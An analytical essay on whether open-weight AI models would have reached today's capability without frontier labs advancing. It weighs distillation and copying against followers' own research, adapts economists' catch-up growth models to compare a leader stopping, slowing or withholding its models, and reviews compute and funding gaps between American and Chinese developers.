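# Whether open AI models would have reached today's capability without frontier leaders pushing ahead

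## The question and what an answer must compare

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights, the numbers adjusted during training, anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and users reach it through an app or a paid interface. The best closed models have been ahead for years, and open-weight models have matched them some months later. The average lag was about four months in early 2026, according to *Open-weight models*, a running collection of measurements by the research institute Epoch AI. People disagree about why the gap stays so small. The developers of open models may depend on the leaders' work, in which case slower progress by the leaders would have slowed them too. Or they may be advancing mostly on their own chips, research and data.

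Frontier leaders are the developers at or near the top in capability, in late 2026 mainly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In October the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its Intelligence Index, a composite of nine evaluations. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led the new version with 58 points, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 57 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 50. Followers are the developers behind the frontier, and those who make the best open-weight models are mostly Chinese. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 on the index, and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 each scored 32.

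### The ratchet objection

Frontier leaders often defend their speed by saying that somebody else, usually China, would otherwise get there first. The ratchet objection is a four-step reply to that defence.

1. A leader trains a model more capable than any before it.
2. Followers learn from the advance, and so reach a capability that they would otherwise have reached later or never.
3. At least one follower publishes the weights of a model with that capability.
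4. Nobody can undo the publication.

If all four hold, each advance by a leader permanently raises the capability of the AI that anyone can run, including people whom a company would refuse as customers.

Hardly anyone disputes that leaders advance or that releasing weights is irreversible. Anthropic, which opposes a ban on open-weight models, wrote in July 2026 that once weights are out "they cannot be withdrawn". Followers don't have to publish their weights, but they keep doing so. Moonshot promised the weights of K3.1 Pro by November 4, and Europa Press, in *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), reported them available on November 5. This could change. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes Alibaba leaning towards closed releases and Meta going back and forth.

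The remaining step is the learning step, and the argument depends on it. If followers would have reached the same capability at the same time on their own, the leaders' push added nothing to what is now public. *America First*, a newsletter essay on whether the United States could slow down alone, points out that some people believe both that China will overtake if American companies ease off and that Chinese progress comes from copying American models. These views are in tension, because if Chinese progress depends on American progress, slowing the American models might slow everyone, even without a treaty.

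In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a researcher at the AI company Zyphra denies the learning step most flatly. Distillation, in current use, means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The researcher grants that this helps but thinks it is a minor cause of Chinese progress, and that this progress would continue if access to American models ended. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the American institute Ai2, is closer to the middle. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (2026), he credits a large part of the catching-up to constant distillation and expects it to matter less as training methods change. Anthropic puts more weight on distillation, saying it can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier, though not level with it. Anthropic has an interest here because it sells the models in question, but its claim is limited.

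Another version of the objection is that the advance could spread by theft. Harjas (2026) argues in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* that the American companies are so poorly secured that a state could steal an automated AI researcher soon after one of them built it. The state would get the whole advance at once, but it would have little reason to publish the model, so this version is more relevant to rivalry between governments than to open weights.

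### Where a leader's help can enter training

Whether followers can do without the leaders depends partly on how developers build a model. The work has three main stages.

In **pretraining**, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge amount of writing and code. This gives it broad knowledge and takes a lot of compute, the processing that developers use for experiments, training and running models. In **supervised fine-tuning**, the model trains on examples of good answers, which human experts or a stronger model can write. In **reinforcement learning** (RL), the model attempts tasks many times, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Often a program checks the results, for instance by running the code the model wrote. Everything after pretraining is called post-training.

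A leader's outputs are easiest to use in supervised fine-tuning or the last part of pretraining. They are hard to use in RL, where the model learns from its own attempts, but they can prepare a model for it. A model that never solves a task gets no signal to learn from, and training it first on examples from a stronger model helps it start solving some. According to *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, developers can manage without these examples by sampling many answers, training on the correct ones and repeating. DeepSeek trained one version of its R1 reasoning model by RL alone, without starter examples, though less efficiently.

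Kimi K3.1 Pro shows how much of a model's development now happens after pretraining. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as Kimi K3 with substantially more post-training compute, used for reinforcement learning across hundreds of domains at once. The score on Moonshot's own test of long coding tasks rose from 55.95% to 61.2%. The gain came from Moonshot's own compute, but the new model would also have kept anything K3 may have learned from American models.

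### What leaders pass on and what followers bring

A leader passes on outputs, methods, and proof that something is possible. Methods spread through papers, gossip, researchers who change jobs, and engineers who work backwards from public hints. Proof matters because a rival who sees that something works knows that the effort will not be wasted. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect. Its example is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, which a small academic team nearly reproduced within seven months using limited public information.

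Leaders also supply evidence of demand. Lambert observes that the best closed models keep opening up more valuable tasks. A follower can then see what customers pay for and skip the products that nobody wanted. Followers can't get this evidence by distilling a model, but leaders can't hide it for long, because selling a product reveals it.

Followers bring their own compute, data and algorithmic research (finding ways to get more capability from the same compute). Their independent progress is what they would gain from these if leaders supplied nothing new. Epoch AI sorts a follower's options into doing its own research, replicating the leaders' innovations and using the leaders' models, and points out that only the follower's own research could take it past the frontier. Leaders also learn methods from followers by reading their papers.

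tilmanr and Schaeffer, in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026), make a similar division for China. On one side they put homegrown capabilities, from domestic compute, talent and data. On the other they put capabilities derived from the United States: smuggled chips, distillation, purchased RL environments (the practice tasks on which models train), espionage and returning staff, and the help that Chinese engineers get from American models in their daily work. That is a sensible list for a government, but it draws the line between countries. Smuggled chips come from a chipmaker, and a pause at OpenAI would not by itself stop them. Nor is every follower Chinese. For the ratchet objection, only what a follower gets from the leaders' advances belongs on the second side.

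### Four versions of a world without the push

"Without leaders pushing ahead" can describe at least four different worlds.

**The leaders stop.** *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes how one company could do this. It would halt its frontier training runs, and possibly its small-scale capability research too, move staff to safety work and products, and resume if no other company followed. Whether it halts the small-scale research matters to followers, because researchers who keep running small experiments keep finding methods, and methods leak. If the company keeps selling its last model, followers can learn from it until they have nearly caught up. After that, they have only their own progress, because the model no longer improves.

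**The leaders slow down.** *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) defines pacing as deliberately running frontier research below its maximum speed, for example under a cap on research compute, while still deploying AI. Followers would still get new outputs and methods, but at a lower rate, and their lag would shrink if they make much progress of their own. Parrack adds that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months, so a steadier pace might lose little or no speed. In that case, the slower frontier would hardly differ from the real one.

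Stopping and slowing are rival proposals in the current debate. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports pacing but rejects a halt. Lifland, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), wants to halt AI research and development as soon as possible, then try to negotiate an international slowdown.

**The leaders advance but withhold their models.** In this scenario, the frontier moves at full speed, but followers lose access to the leaders' outputs. *Parker Whitfill's quick takes* supposes that GPT 6 helps to train GPT 7, which helps to train GPT 8. A follower who can use GPT 8 may then train GPT 9 with it without paying for the earlier steps. Whitfill asks whether anyone has explained how OpenAI could stop GPT 8 from helping competitors. A reply suggests that leaders are more likely to use their best models internally and release weaker or narrower ones.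 Followers could still learn from leaders' announcements, departing staff and theft, so this scenario tests how much of their learning depends on outputs alone.

**The leaders never led.** This scenario is the largest change and the hardest to reason about. Epoch AI credits OpenAI and Google with modern language models built on the Transformer (the neural network design behind nearly all of them), the scaling laws that relate a model's performance to its compute, and reasoning models. Without these advances, open models would surely be weaker today, unless another company had taken the leaders' place, as one probably would have at some point. Nobody can choose this scenario now, so it matters more for assigning credit and blame than for policy.

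Each of these needs a starting date. A stop in 2022 would have slowed followers far more than one in December 2026, because they have since absorbed four more years of the leaders' work.

### Level and timing

Let *A*(*t*) be the capability of the best open-weight model at date *t* in the actual world, and *B*(*t*) the capability of the best one at that date in one of the imagined worlds. Three separate comparisons follow.

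- The level open models ever reach: whether *B* eventually climbs as high as *A*.
- The level they reach by a date: the difference *A*(*t*) − *B*(*t*).
- The date they reach a level: the delay *d* for which *B*(*t* + *d*) = *A*(*t*).

Suppose open models would go from 46 points to 60 in six months with the leaders' help and in eighteen months without it. After six months, the models anyone can download would be better with that help than without it. Open models would also reach 60 points a year sooner, but the highest level they ever reach would be the same.

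A slower frontier would lower that final level only if something, such as a lack of money, a law or a lasting chip shortage, kept followers from ever reaching it. Anthropic argues that China can't build models more powerful than America's without American chips because it makes too few of its own. Epoch AI expects chip limits to remain a constraint for the next two or three years but is much less sure after that. On that view, a shortage would mostly delay followers, as would losing the leaders' help, unless the delay lasted long enough for governments to agree on permanent restrictions.

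Delay can still matter a lot, even if it doesn't change the final level of capability. Anthropic worries that a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while defences would take years to put in place. Lifland thinks that making advanced AI safe needs many years of slowdown. For both purposes, a delay of three months is very different from a delay of five years.

"Today's capability" also covers several skills. In Artificial Analysis's October tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored highest of all models, open or closed, on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, with 67%. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which covers scientific research tasks, it scored 34% and GPT-6 Astra scored 63%. Followers might well have reached today's level by themselves in coding but not in science, or the reverse.

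### Why no single kind of evidence settles it

We can observe only the history in which the frontier leaders pushed ahead, and that history fits more than one explanation. SemiAnalysis, in *Are Open Models Catching Up*, finds that open models closed the gap to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with the release of Meta's Llama 3.1 in July 2024, and that DeepSeek V3 matched GPT-4o that December. Either copying the leaders or developing independently with less compute and a later start would produce that sequence.

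Each kind of evidence therefore covers part of the question. Figures on chips and spending help show whether followers could afford to go on alone. The history of a method establishes who found it first, but not how long the next person would have taken. Experiments can measure what a model gains from a stronger model's outputs, usually one small model at a time, but they cannot measure the value of knowing that something is possible. Records of use show how much followers took from closed models, without showing how much it improved their own. The lag between open and closed models combines the effects of every cause. Forecasters try to answer the whole question using judgement.

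*America First* also suggests measuring the share of any non-American release that derives from the public capabilities of American models. That figure would be useful, but it could mislead, since a follower may make heavy use of something it could replace. The Zyphra researcher suspects that Chinese developers prefer model outputs to human experts because the outputs are far cheaper for much the same quality, and notes that China has plenty of experts who could write the data instead.

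## A simple model of a follower that both copies and innovates

Economists have long faced a similar problem in studying countries' growth. A country behind the technological frontier can grow by adopting techniques from elsewhere or by inventing its own, and its growth rate doesn't show how much comes from each. Economists' models of this catch-up are simple, and with small changes they fit the developers of open-weight models.

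### How economists model catching up

In *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, Nelson and Phelps (1966) wanted to explain why education pays more when technology is changing. Their evidence came from American farming, where better-educated farmers tended to adopt new methods earlier. Their model separates the theoretical level of technology, *T*, which the best available techniques would allow, from the level in practice, *P*. *T* grows at a constant rate that the model takes as given.

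In the simpler of their two versions, practice follows theory after a fixed lag, which is shorter where managers are better educated. Nelson and Phelps weren't satisfied with this, because people should adopt new techniques faster when they have more to gain from them. So in the other version practice rises each year by a fixed fraction *k* of the remaining distance:

d*P*/d*t* = *k*(*T* − *P*)

If practice grows more slowly than theory, the proportional gap between them widens, which makes practice grow faster. This continues until both grow at the same rate and the gap stops changing. Education raises *k*, so a better-educated economy ends up closer to the frontier, but in the long run it grows no faster than any other. The gap is wider when the frontier moves faster, and it shrinks towards zero if the frontier stops.

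In this model, nobody behind the frontier invents anything. If the leading AI companies are the frontier, the ratchet objection holds in full, because open models could never pass what the leaders had built by the time they stopped.

The two versions also differ on how quickly a follower would catch up after the leader stops. With a fixed lag, a follower six months behind catches up exactly six months later. In the other version, more than a third of the gap remains after six months and about an eighth after a year. Reading "six months behind" as "would catch up in six months" assumes a fixed lag, which Nelson and Phelps thought was the less realistic version.

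In *Technological Diffusion, Convergence, and Growth* (1995; journal version 1997), Barro and Sala-i-Martin argue that followers grow faster than leaders because copying is cheaper than inventing over some range. But copying tends to get more expensive as the follower draws closer, which slows its growth. The follower settles at a fixed fraction of the leader's level, and discoveries in the leading economies drive growth everywhere. They add that where intellectual property rights are weak, leaders have too little reason to invent and followers have too much reason to copy. A leader's pace may therefore depend partly on how easily others can copy it.

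These two models leave out the follower's own inventions. Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, a draft of a handbook chapter that appeared in 2005, include them. With *F* for the follower's productivity and *L* for the leader's, the follower's growth rate is

*g* + *c*(*L*/*F* − 1)

where *g* is growth from its own innovation and *c* is the strength of copying. Both rise with education. As long as the leader innovates fastest, every follower ends up growing at the leader's rate, at a constant fraction of the leader's level. A follower with a higher *g* gets a higher fraction and the same final growth rate.

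Benhabib and Spiegel then allow for the possibility that a country far behind can't use the newest techniques, for example because they suit economies with much more capital. They replace the copying term with *c*(1 − *F*/*L*), which can never exceed *c* however wide the gap becomes. With this change, a follower whose *g* and *c* add up to less than the leader's growth rate falls further and further behind.

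They compared the two forms on 84 countries from 1960 to 1995, and the data weakly favoured the second. They estimated that a country's adults needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling in 1960 for it to match the productivity growth of the United States. Of the 27 countries below that threshold, 22 fell further behind, whereas 49 of all 84 grew faster than the United States. Benhabib and Spiegel point out that this isn't a formal test. Still, it suggests that catching up requires some minimum ability to absorb other people's work, which the best open-weight developers plainly have.

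### A version for open models

Suppose the leader gains 1 point of capability a month. A point here simply means a month of the leader's progress at its present speed, and has nothing to do with the scores on any benchmark. The follower stands for the open-weight developers as a group, since they learn from one another's papers and weights. Each month it gains

*g* + *cD*

points. *D* is the gap to the leader. The own rate *g* is the follower's independent progress. The copying rate *c* is the share of the gap that it closes each month by learning from the leader in any way.

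Each month the leader adds 1 point to the gap and the follower takes away *g* + *cD*, so the gap changes by 1 − *g* − *cD*. It stops changing when this is zero:

*D* = (1 − *g*)/*c*

If the gap is wider than this, the follower has more to copy and gains more than 1 point a month, so the gap shrinks. If the gap is narrower, it grows. Either way, the follower ends up improving at the same rate as the leader, as in the economists' models.

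Now compare two followers.

- **Case A** mostly copies: *g* = 0.2 and *c* = 0.133, so the gap is 0.8/0.133 = 6 points.
- **Case B** mostly innovates: *g* = 0.7 and *c* = 0.05, so the gap is 0.3/0.05 = 6 points.

In both cases, the follower is six months behind the frontier and gains one point a month. Copying supplies 80% of that gain in case A and 30% in case B.

**If the leader stops**, the gap shrinks by *g* + *cD* a month. Solving for the time at which it reaches zero from a starting gap *D*₀ gives

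(1/*c*) × ln(1 + *cD*₀/*g*)

which is 7.5 × ln 5, or about 12 months, in case A, and 20 × ln 1.43, or about 7 months, in case B. Both take longer than the six-month lag because copying fades as the gap closes. The mostly copying follower loses more of its speed on the way. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a paper on how long rival governments could sustain a joint pause in AI, derives the same formula.

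Once the follower has caught up, it has nothing left to copy and advances only at rate *g*. The next 12 points take 12/0.2 = 60 months in case A and 12/0.7 ≈ 17 months in case B. If the leader had kept advancing, they would have taken 12 months in both cases.

**If the leader halves its pace** to 0.5 points a month, and its level on that day is set to zero, the follower starts at −6. Without the slowdown, the leader would reach 24 after 24 months and the follower 18. With it, the leader reaches only 12. In case A, the gap narrows towards (0.5 − 0.2)/0.133 = 2.25 points. At month 24 it is still 2.4 points, which puts the follower at 9.6. In case B, the same formula gives a gap of −4, which means that the follower overtakes the leader. This happens after about 18 months, at a level of 9.2, and the follower then gains 0.7 points a month to reach 13.1 at month 24. The follower reaches level 18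 in month 40.5 in case A and month 31 in case B, about 16.5 and 7 months later than it would have without the slowdown.

Gan's general rule is that a leader never loses its lead if it advances at least as fast as the follower does on its own. A slower leader eventually loses its lead if both keep advancing.

The same calculation applies if the leader keeps advancing at full speed but withholds its models. In the extreme case, withholding them ends all copying at once, although in practice some methods would still leak.

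| What the leader does | Level after 24 months, case A | Level after 24 months, case B | Delay in reaching level 18, case A | Delay in reaching level 18, case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its pace | 18 | 18 | none | none |
| Halves its pace | 9.6 | 13.1 | 16.5 months | 7 months |
| Stops | 2.4 | 11.8 | 78 months | 9 months |
| Keeps its pace, ends all copying | −1.2 | 10.8 | 96 months | 10 months |

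In case B, halving the leader's pace delays open models almost as much as stopping the leader does. In case A, a stop delays them by more than six years, and halving the pace delays them by less than a year and a half. So whether the leader slows down or stops matters far more for open models if they mostly copy. In both cases, a stop delays open models less than a complete end to copying would, because they can still learn from the six points of work the leader finished before stopping.

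### Why a steady lag does not reveal its cause

A measured lag gives one equation, (1 − *g*)/*c* = 6, with two unknowns. Both a follower with no research of its own (*g* = 0, *c* = 0.167) and a nearly independent one (*g* = 0.9, *c* = 0.017) fit it. Open models improve as fast as closed ones under every such combination, so measuring their rate of improvement doesn't determine *g* and *c* either.

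A lasting change in the leader's speed would, in principle, help tell the two cases apart. If the leader doubled its pace while *g* and *c* stayed the same, the gap would eventually settle at 13.5 points in case A and 26 in case B, or lags of about 7 and 13 months at the new speed. But the gap adjusts slowly. After a year at double speed, the lags would be 6 and 7.5 months, and measurements of the lag are hardly precise enough to distinguish them. Whatever sped up the leader, such as AI that writes research code, would probably also raise the follower's own rate.

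To split the follower's progress between copying and innovation, Gan uses a second number. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, proposed that a follower four to eight months behind would need roughly 12 months to catch a leader that stopped. From this, Gan calculates that copying would account for 94% of the follower's progress with a four-month lead, 80% with six months and 58% with eight. The six-month result is almost exactly case A. But the 12 months is a judgement made for a scenario, and no leader has stopped for long enough to check it. If a follower six months behind needed a little over seven months to catch up, the share would be 30%, as in case B. Gan says that the model implies these shares and that nobody has measured them.

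Benhabib and Spiegel had more informative data, since their 84 countries stood at very different distances from the leader, but they still had trouble telling a country's own innovation from copying. They estimated their equation four ways using schooling in 1960. Their estimates of *g* ranged from slightly below zero, which they call implausible, to 0.0063, and those of *c* ranged from 0.0072 to 0.0268.

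Faster progress by developers that are behind also doesn't prove that they are copying. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) used data from LM Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. They found that developers improve more in the categories where they lag their competitors, which is the pattern a *cD* term would produce. In their theory, though, convergence can come from diminishing returns, because a developer that is behind in mathematics has easier gains left there than one already near the top. They also found that stronger frontier models from rivals don't predict stronger new models, and they caution that observational data can't identify the mechanism.

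### When a delay becomes a lower ceiling

Even in case A, the follower reaches level 18 after the leader stops, though it takes 102 months instead of 24. It then passes every higher level too, because *g* stays above some fixed positive rate. As long as that holds, slowing or stopping the leader changes when the follower reaches each level, but not whether it does. The effect can be permanent only if the follower's own progress runs out, so the assumptions about *g* matter most.

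**The follower's own rate may depend on the leader.** Leaders show that demand exists, which helps followers raise money, and they show what is possible, which guides followers' research. Both effects would weaken after a stop. Suppose *g* fell by half on the day the leader stopped. The follower would take 16 months to draw level in case A and another 120 to gain the next 12 points. In case B it would take 12 months to draw level and another 34 to gain those points. These delays are long, but the follower's capability still has no ceiling in either case.

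If *g* kept declining, halving every year after the stop, the follower's capability would approach a ceiling 1.4 points above the leader's last level in case A and 7.3 points above it in case B. Something like this could happen if funding kept shrinking, or if new ideas became steadily harder to find and followers couldn't buy more compute to make up for it.

The follower's own rate of progress, *g*, could also rise. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months even during a pause, and that a developer's research capacity therefore doubles every year. If *g* in case A grew that fast from the day of the stop, the follower would draw level after 10 months and gain the next 12 points in another 19 months, compared with 60 at a constant rate. With this kind of growth, a follower can even catch up in less time than its original lag. In Gan's full model, a follower that has as much compute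 as the leader but is six months behind catches up in 4.4 months.

Followers may also invent little today because they gain more from copying. Benhabib and Spiegel consider how a country should divide its skilled people between copying and inventing. In a simple linear case, it may do best to put everyone on copying while the gap with the leader is wide, and everyone on inventing once the gap has narrowed past some threshold. A follower that behaved this way would look like case A while the leader kept advancing and more like case B soon after the leader stopped. Its present *g* would then understate how well it would do alone.

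**Copying may get harder** near the frontier, as Barro and Sala-i-Martin suppose, or far from it, as in Benhabib and Spiegel's second form. Leaders could also make it harder by hiding more of their work. Each of these would lower *c*. With *c* at half its value, the gap in case A would settle at 12 points. With *c* at zero, the gap would widen forever, by 0.8 points a month in case A and 0.3 in case B. The follower's own level would still keep rising, so harder copying can't produce a ceiling by itself. It does reduce what followers gain from a leader's advances, and so reduces the harm that the ratchet objection attributes to those advances.

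**Progress may stall at a compute limit.** The effect of that limit depends on whether the leaders' methods can raise it. If a follower's chips can't train anything beyond level 10, whatever its engineers know, then open models end at level 10 whether or not leaders push ahead. Leaders pushing ahead only means that open models get there sooner.

But better methods get more capability from the same chips, and many of those methods come from leaders. Suppose instead that the follower's own research, on the compute it has, can take it only to level 5, while copied methods would let it go higher. If the leader stops today, at level zero, open models end at 5, but if it continues to 18 before stopping, they approach 18. That 13-point difference is permanent and comes entirely from the leader's continued progress. Above level 5, this follower makes no inventions of its own, like the one Nelson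 and Phelps described.

If the leader only slows down, even this follower eventually reaches the level it otherwise would have. A leader at half pace reaches level 18 after 36 months instead of 18 months, and the follower still advances behind it. The follower's final level falls only if its own progress runs out and the leader stops for good, or at least ends up at a lower level.

Governments could also turn a delay into a permanent cap on capability by agreeing on limits before followers arrive. After a stop, a government that wanted a limit in place before open models reached level 18 would have eight and a half years to negotiate one in case A and less than three in case B.

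## Whether followers have the compute and data to advance alone

Economists divide a country's growth into the parts due to more machines, more workers and better methods. The same accounting can give a rough value for *g*, the follower's own rate of progress, which the simple model left open. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines effective compute as the compute a developer uses multiplied by the efficiency of its software, which includes both algorithms and data. Software efficiency doubles when the same result takes half the compute. If a developer's compute triples in a year and its software efficiency doubles, its effective compute grows sixfold.

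### The tenfold gap

In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese makers of open-weight models, combined. OpenAI outspent them by even more, according to Epoch AI, which calls developers like MiniMax and Z.ai "compute-poor".

The gap is larger for research and development alone. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports, from the companies' stock-market listing documents, that MiniMax spent $141 million on R&D compute in a year and Z.ai spent $216 million. OpenAI spent about $5 billion in 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate, or 23 to 35 times as much. Z.ai's figure excludes hardware it owns, and both companies are much smaller than Alibaba or ByteDance, so the gap for Chinese developers in general is probably narrower.

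The training run that produces a released model accounts for a minority of a developer's R&D spending. Denain and Wu estimated the compute used for each release, converted it to dollars using assumed chip prices and utilisation, and compared the total with R&D spending. By their estimate, final runs took 9.6% at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models.

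These shares bear on how much followers copy, because a developer that learns from the leaders which ideas work should need fewer experiments and put more of its compute into final runs. MiniMax fits that prediction, but Z.ai doesn't. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without that model, the share falls to about 12%. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive, but it does rule out the possibility that followers skip research and simply use the leaders' methods. Some of their experiments may still go into figuring out how those methods work.

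According to Epoch AI's analysis, a follower's own research, replication and use of the leaders' models narrow the gap only if they help the poorer side more than the richer one. If both sides use the same technique, a tenfold gap stays tenfold.

A shortage of compute pushes followers to try risky software ideas that could save it, while leaders have more to lose if such an idea fails in a huge training run. DeepSeek is the best example. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* credits it with three techniques that let its V3 model beat Meta's Llama 3 using a tenth of the compute. But leaders can run more experiments and pay researchers more. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs. Epoch AI therefore expects the leaders to innovate faster.

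Knowledge also flows from followers to leaders, especially when followers publish their models. Even if a follower understood a new method on the day of its release, it would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leader continued to advance.

Training on the leaders' outputs is the only route that clearly favours developers with fewer resources. Epoch AI guesses, from evidence it calls patchy, that this cuts the compute needed severalfold, but less than tenfold.

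It concludes that the three together probably don't close a tenfold gap. But this is about catching up with a leader that keeps advancing, and a follower could fail to do that while still making good progress of its own.

### How much compute the open models used

Few developers publish the compute behind their models, so most figures are outside estimates. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, used 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Its figure for OpenAI's o1, which R1 followed, is 4 × 10²⁵, but it calls this a speculative guess, which assumes that o1 started from GPT-4o and needed little further training. Epoch AI also estimates that xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, was the first model to use more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and that about 30 models will have done so by the start of 2027 if the trend holds.

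Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is much larger than R1. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for each token (a word or part of a word). A standard approximation of training compute is six times the number of active parameters times the number of training tokens. Assuming Moonshot trained K3 on 20 to 50 trillion tokens, pretraining took 1.2 to 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That would be three to eight times R1's total, and K3 would have needed 160 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

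K3 also marks a change of direction. According to GenAI Assembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, open developers had spent two years expanding reinforcement learning while most of their models stayed near one trillion parameters. *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, describes K3's emphasis on pretraining as a correction of Moonshot's earlier formula of distillation plus reinforcement learning. Larger pretraining runs depend more on a follower's own chips and less on the outputs of other developers' models.

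Epoch AI compared the ten largest Chinese training runs at each date with the ten largest elsewhere. From late 2021 to January 2025, the compute used in the Chinese runs grew 2.9-fold a year, and in the others 4.8-fold. At the 2.9-fold rate, Chinese developers would have needed about two years to reach the level others had already reached, which implies a roughly eightfold gap. The data are almost two years old and include closed models.

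Nathan Lambert argues in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* that Chinese companies adopted AI later than American ones, so their developers have fewer users to serve and can put a larger share of their chips into training. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and serving users in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The gap in research compute could then be smaller than the gap in total compute, although the MiniMax and Z.ai figures are evidence against this. Lambert also found that researchers at Moonshot were shocked by the suggestion that an average OpenAI researcher might have a few thousand top chips to work with.

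### Whose demand pays for the chips

Followers buy or rent compute in a market that grew largely around the leaders. The largest cloud companies have quadrupled their spending on data centres and equipment since OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). That spending pays for better chips and more rentable capacity, which followers also use. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*, cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips outside China were decisive for developing K3.

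According to the same article, the United States is restricting Chinese companies' use of American chips in foreign data centres. If Moonshot loses access to these chips entirely, insiders expect the interval between its top models to grow from six months to twelve or more, which would delay Kimi K4 to the middle of 2027. If they are right, chips rented abroad account for perhaps half of Moonshot's present speed. But these chips, like smuggled ones, would still be available if the leaders paused.

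The followers' funding from investors depends more directly on the leaders. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot together have annualised revenue of about $2 billion, against more than $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 虎嗅网. The three can't pay for their expansion from sales. Moonshot raised about $7.5 billion in 2026, and DeepSeek raised some 50 billion yuan (also about $7.5 billion) and is seeking as much again. Investors value the Chinese companies at a higher multiple of revenue than their American peers because they expect sales to grow, and the best evidence for that growth is what OpenAI and Anthropic already earn. If the leaders stalled, investors would probably become less confident.

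Chinese start-ups are short of money, with about a tenth of the funds available to American ones, according to Yap (2026) in *China's AI startups can match the U.S.'s models*. Stan (2026) reports in *China's AI financing gap* that DeepSeek's founder said, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models."

The larger Chinese companies have more resources of their own. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*, a September 2026 study of 13 companies, projects that their spending on AI infrastructure will double this year to $139 billion and reach $193 billion in 2027. That is about a sixth of the American level. The money comes from bank loans, share sales and older businesses such as e-commerce and advertising, which would survive a pause by American AI companies. But Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together had negative free cash flow in the first half of 2026, and Rhodium thinks further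 expansion depends on the stock market. It expects state money to go mostly to chipmaking and much less to model developers.

Domestic chips would be the most independent source of compute. Rhodium reports rising supply from SMIC, China's main chip manufacturer, but volumes are still small compared with Nvidia's. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an analysis of company roadmaps in which Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic wants tighter export controls, so it has reason to choose a low figure. Still, Chinese developers rely on foreign chips for their best models, which suggests that domestic chips are not yet enough.

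A halt by the leaders could make compute easier for followers to get. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic together used the equivalent of about 4.5 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, with wide margins of error. If the leaders stopped training, the share they devote to R&D would become free, but much of it would probably go to serving customers, since demand for AI output is growing faster than supply. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* also estimates that the five best-resourced developers together use less than half of the world's AI compute, so demand from other buyers also affects how easy it is to get.

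### What better algorithms are worth at a tenth of the compute

If software improves quickly for everyone, a follower can advance on the chips it has. Epoch AI's best guess is that the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold each year, with a plausible range from twofold to fiftyfold. An older, widely used estimate for pretraining is threefold a year. Researchers have recently examined how much of this improvement a small developer gets.

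Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, started from an estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models, replaced one modern component at a time with its older counterpart, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same quality. For most components, this less than doubled the compute needed. All the modern components together, including the Transformer, cut the compute needed 7.9-fold, well short of the 21.7-fold that multiplying the separate gains would predict.

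Gundlach and colleagues then trained Transformers and LSTMs, the older design that Transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at a low quality threshold to 29-fold at a higher one. Extending the trend to 2023 compute budgets gives a 352-fold gain from the Transformer and a further 3.7-fold gain from better rules for dividing compute between a bigger model and more text. Together, these two changes make up 88% of the gain the researchers could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale. But at very small scale, a decade of algorithmic progress may have been worth only about 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware.

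They conclude that better algorithms have favoured developers with more compute. Their evidence is thin at the scales that matter, because their largest experiments used about a hundred-thousandth of the compute to which they extend the trend. They also did not test data or reinforcement learning. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests another explanation, that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large scale because compute was growing and they searched at that scale. With fixed compute, they might have found different ones.

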